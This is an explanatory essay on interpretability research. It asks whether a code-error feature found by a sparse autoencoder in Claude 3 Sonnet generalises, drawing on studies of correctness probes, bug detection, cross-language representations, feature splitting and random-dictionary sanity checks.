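The code-error feature comes from one dictionary trained on one model. Other models may have signals for faulty code without having this exact feature, and they may or may not use the same signals for different programming languages. Even a second dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet might not contain the feature.

### Signals of incorrect code in other models

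In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kriz Tahimic and Charibeth Cheng looked for features related to correctness in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each prompt described a task, listed three tests and ended with "# Solution:". A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests.

The researchers recorded the features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. They searched all 26 layers for the features whose strength differed most between problems the model later solved and problems it failed. These features predict whether the model's answer will be right, whereas the code-error feature responds to a mistake already in the text. A feature could predict failure by tracking how hard a problem looks, without representing bugs.

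The best feature for predicting failure had an F1 score of 0.821. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged programs that really are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong programs that the feature flags). Tahimic and Cheng describe this as reliable error detection and suggest using the feature as an alarm. But Gemma solved only 29.9% of the problems, so about 70% of its programs were wrong. A rule that always answers "incorrect" would have a precision of 70.1% and a recall of 100%, which gives

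F1 = 2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) ≈ 0.824

The feature did almost the same thing as this rule. It caught 98.5% of the wrong programs, but only 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong. A more informative measure is AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a random wrong program scores higher than a random correct one. The feature's AUC was about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5, so it only weakly distinguished wrong programs from correct ones.

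The researchers steered the model with another feature, one that was active more often before correct answers, by adding its direction to the residual stream. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs, including a character-counting function that had returned zero for every character, but it broke 14.66% of the correct ones. On 1,000 problems, steering would fix about 28 programs and break about 44.

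The researchers also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along this direction. That broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. The damaged outputs were often comments or empty strings, so the direction seems necessary for writing code at all, which is different from distinguishing good code from bad.

### Bugs already present in the code

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, studied a task closer to what the code-error feature does. They ran GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B on Java functions with known bugs and on a corrected version of each. They selected the autoencoder features that differed most between the two versions, then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to label each function as buggy or corrected.

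The table compares the F1 scores from both studies with the score from always giving the same answer. The same-answer scores for MBPP are approximate because they are based on the model's overall pass rate.

| Test | Reported F1 | F1 from a constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, predicting "incorrect" | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| MBPP, predicting "correct" | 0.504 | 0.460 |
| MBPP, predicting "incorrect" in the instruction-tuned model | 0.772 | 0.762 |
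| Java, 90 recent bugs from GitHub | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Java, 488 bugs from open-source projects | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Java, 162 artificial bugs | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The MBPP rows weaken Tahimic and Cheng's conclusion that models represent errors more clearly than correctness. The feature for correct code has a much lower F1 than the feature for errors, but it beats its constant answer by more, and the two features have similar AUCs. Most of the difference in F1 comes from how many programs were wrong.

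The Java results are better evidence of a signal for visible bugs, although the highest score comes from a small test. The researchers kept 20% of each dataset for testing, so the test for the set of 90 bugs used about 36 functions. The classifier also combined several features, so its success does not show that either model has a single feature for bugs in general. Melo and colleagues caution that their features might reflect superficial patterns in the text.

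### Probes without an autoencoder

Researchers train a linear probe directly on a model's activations, using labelled examples to find a weighted sum of the activations that separates two groups. A probe can find information that a dictionary misses, but researchers have to choose the concept in advance.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B using 444 programming problems. As in the MBPP study, the probe read the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the model's first answer would pass. Its AUC was 0.881. Longer prompts might describe harder problems, so Di Cicco removed the part of each vector entry that prompt length could predict linearly. The AUC fell only to 0.842, compared with 0.657 for a probe given only the length.

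This signal is much stronger than that of the single Gemma feature, but length is only one sign of difficulty. The problems ranged from easy to hard, so a probe that detected difficulty could predict many failures without detecting the model's particular mistakes.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, instead gave four models finished programs. They built a direction from the difference between the models' activations on correct and incorrect programs, then used it to pick the correct program from four candidates, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The results depended heavily on the setup. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external software libraries, one version reached 71–77% across the four models when they averaged the activations over the program, but only 48–54% when they used the last token. On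 HumanEval, which has simpler problems, the last token worked better.

Accuracy also depended on the training examples. Directions trained on BigCodeBench programs were correct 52% of the time on average across the setups. Those trained on a separate set of artificial tasks were correct 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

One experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues resembles the comparison between "right" and "rihgt". They made single small changes to correct programs, such as turning `a + b` into `a - b`, and kept the altered versions that failed their tests. A direction trained on these pairs identified the correct program in 83.3% of new pairs from BigCodeBench. With four independently written programs, it picked a correct one only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for similar directions trained on ordinary failed attempts.

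The result on pairs is encouraging because changes such as swapping a plus for a minus are often silent logic errors, which the tests of the code-error feature did not cover. But the models may have seen the benchmark's solutions during training and recognised the unaltered version. The poor result on independent programs also suggests that a signal can detect planted faults without measuring correctness in general. The published tests of the code-error feature give little evidence of how it would perform on independent programs, which are harder to judge.

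In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) studied real software rather than short problems. They recorded 22,714 runs in which one of two models edited a codebase over many steps. Their probes predicted, with an AUC of up to 0.83, whether the current code passed its tests. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, so memorising the training data does not explain the result. The signal was usually strongest in the middle layers.

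An agent that has just run the tests has the results in its context, so the probe may partly detect reported failures rather than the model's own judgement of the code. Silva and colleagues also note that the agent may not use the information their probes find. The evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet is better on that point, because steering the code-error feature changed the model's predictions.

### Do models represent different programming languages in the same way?

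The controlled tests on Claude 3 Sonnet covered Python, C and Scheme. Two studies of other models covered more languages, but used working code and looked mainly at neurons rather than autoencoder features.

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) studied C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by how strongly a small change in that activation would affect the model's prediction loss. They then set selected neurons to zero and measured how many programming problems the model could solve within three attempts.

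In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 315 neurons specific to Go cut the success rate in Go from 34.8% to 4.3% but left Java unchanged at 49.4%. Another 12,087 neurons, less than 1% of the total, mattered in all five languages. Without them the model solved no problems in any language. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered success rates to 8–21%.

Yin and colleagues then compared the model's activations for the same program written in different languages. The activations were most alike in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 15. In those layers, a probe was also least accurate at identifying the grammatical role of each token. The middle layers therefore seem to represent what a program does more than the syntax of the language it is written in. This fits Anthropic's decision to look for abstract features halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet.

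Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, used a stricter comparison. They took 581 pieces of code, each available in seven languages, and counted how often a piece was closer to its translation than to any non-matching piece. Just before the final layer, this happened about 90% of the time on average. But the translations usually kept the same variable names and comments, so shared words may have helped. The tests with "rihgt" have the same weakness. Yin and colleagues found that a program's representation stayed similar after they replaced its variable names, but they tested this within one language at a time.

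The two studies differ on how easily researchers can separate the languages. Kargaran and colleagues struggled to find neurons specific to C# or Java and suggested that these languages share many neurons with others. But they selected neurons by how often each one was active in a given language. When Yin and colleagues tried that method, removing the neurons it picked out for Python lowered Python performance by only 7.7%, compared with 82.9% for neurons chosen by their own method. Some of the apparent sharing may therefore come from a poor selection method. Removing the C++ neurons from Llama 3.1 8B also reduced its Java performance by 36%, so related languages do still overlap.

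These findings make it more plausible that a feature found in Python, C and Scheme would work in other languages too, but they are not conclusive because neither study used buggy code. A model could represent "this function adds two numbers" the same way in every language and still have separate signals for undefined names in Python and in C. The study of coding agents provides more direct evidence. Its probes for passing tests still worked when the researchers moved them from a Python benchmark to one with three additional languages, although Python code in the second benchmark could explain some of that success.

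### Would a larger dictionary split the feature?

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, one broad feature often becomes several narrower ones. This is called feature splitting. For example, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

The training penalty helps explain why this happens. Suppose a model represents "code error" and "Python" along two perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present at strength 1. A dictionary with one feature for each can reconstruct the vector exactly, with a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary with a dedicated "error in Python" feature, pointing halfway between the two directions, can reconstruct the same vector exactly with a single activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. A larger dictionary has room for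 more of these combined features.

The code-error feature might therefore look broad partly because it comes from the smallest dictionary. A larger one might have separate features for undefined names, division by zero and type errors, or for errors in each programming language. The model itself could still have a general representation of errors, as in the example above, where it has a "code error" direction whichever dictionary describes it.

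Splitting can also leave gaps in a general feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a feature for words starting with S that fails to fire on "short" because a feature for that word fires instead. Researchers call this absorption. If a dictionary had a separate feature for division by zero, its general error feature might not fire on `1 / 0`. The code-error feature does fire on that input, but absorption could make it miss other kinds of error.

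The LessWrong post that criticised the feature's label also compared the paper's published lists of safety-related features. Of 22 such features from the smallest dictionary, it found only seven in the list for the largest. A reply pointed out that the list was not exhaustive, so the other 15 could have been present but unlisted. Some could also have split into features with narrower labels. Readers therefore cannot use these lists to trace most of the features from one dictionary to the other, or to establish how many disappeared.

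Anthropic could check whether the two larger dictionaries contain a similar code-error feature. All three dictionaries were trained on the same layer, so researchers could look for similar directions in the larger two and run the original test inputs through them.

### Would the same training produce it twice?

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ, because training starts from random numbers that depend on the random seed. Barez and colleagues, drawing on experiments by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same from one seed to another. Common features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare or specialised ones vary more.

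Nobody has published a second run of Anthropic's smallest dictionary, so it is unclear whether the code-error feature would reappear in one. Its meaning seems fairly clear, but the paper does not report how often it fires. If it failed to reappear, the steering results would still hold, because they depend on adding a direction to Claude 3 Sonnet and not on how often training finds that direction. But it would weaken the claim that this feature is *the* unit the model uses for code errors, since another run might divide the same information differently and reconstruct the model's activations just as well.

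### How well do partly random dictionaries do?

The experiments with barely trained directions that Shi and colleagues cited raise further doubt about what training contributes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary autoencoders alongside versions with some parts held at or near random values. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay within about 37° of its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

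On Gemma 2 2B, this restricted version came close to full training on several standard measures:

- For interpretability, a language model used each feature's label to predict which texts would activate it. The scores were 0.87 for the restricted version and 0.90 for full training.
- For detecting a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, with one feature, they were 0.69 and 0.72.
- For changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

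Even with this restriction, the autoencoders could learn a good deal. A direction 37° from its starting point can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point, while a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually have a similarity close to zero. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to around 0.6, and the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison.

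A separate experiment used artificial data, for which the researchers knew the true features. They created 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. None of the four was the type Anthropic used, but the result shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them. This is a reason not to rely on the figure of at least 65% of variance explained for Claude 3 Sonnet.

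Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the usual measures, not a rejection of autoencoders. They also note that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had about a million features, so finding one that fired on "rihgt" in Python would be weak evidence on its own. A chance match would be much less likely to also fire on `1 / 0`, stay inactive on the same typo in prose and produce a well-formed error report when clamped.

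Those further tests are better evidence for the code-error feature than any average score for its dictionary, but they lack a random control. Anthropic could train a partly random dictionary on the same activations, search it just as hard for a code-error feature, and run the same tests on the best candidate. If that candidate passed, the original results would show that Claude 3 Sonnet's activations contain information about errors, but not that ordinary dictionary training had found a special direction for it.
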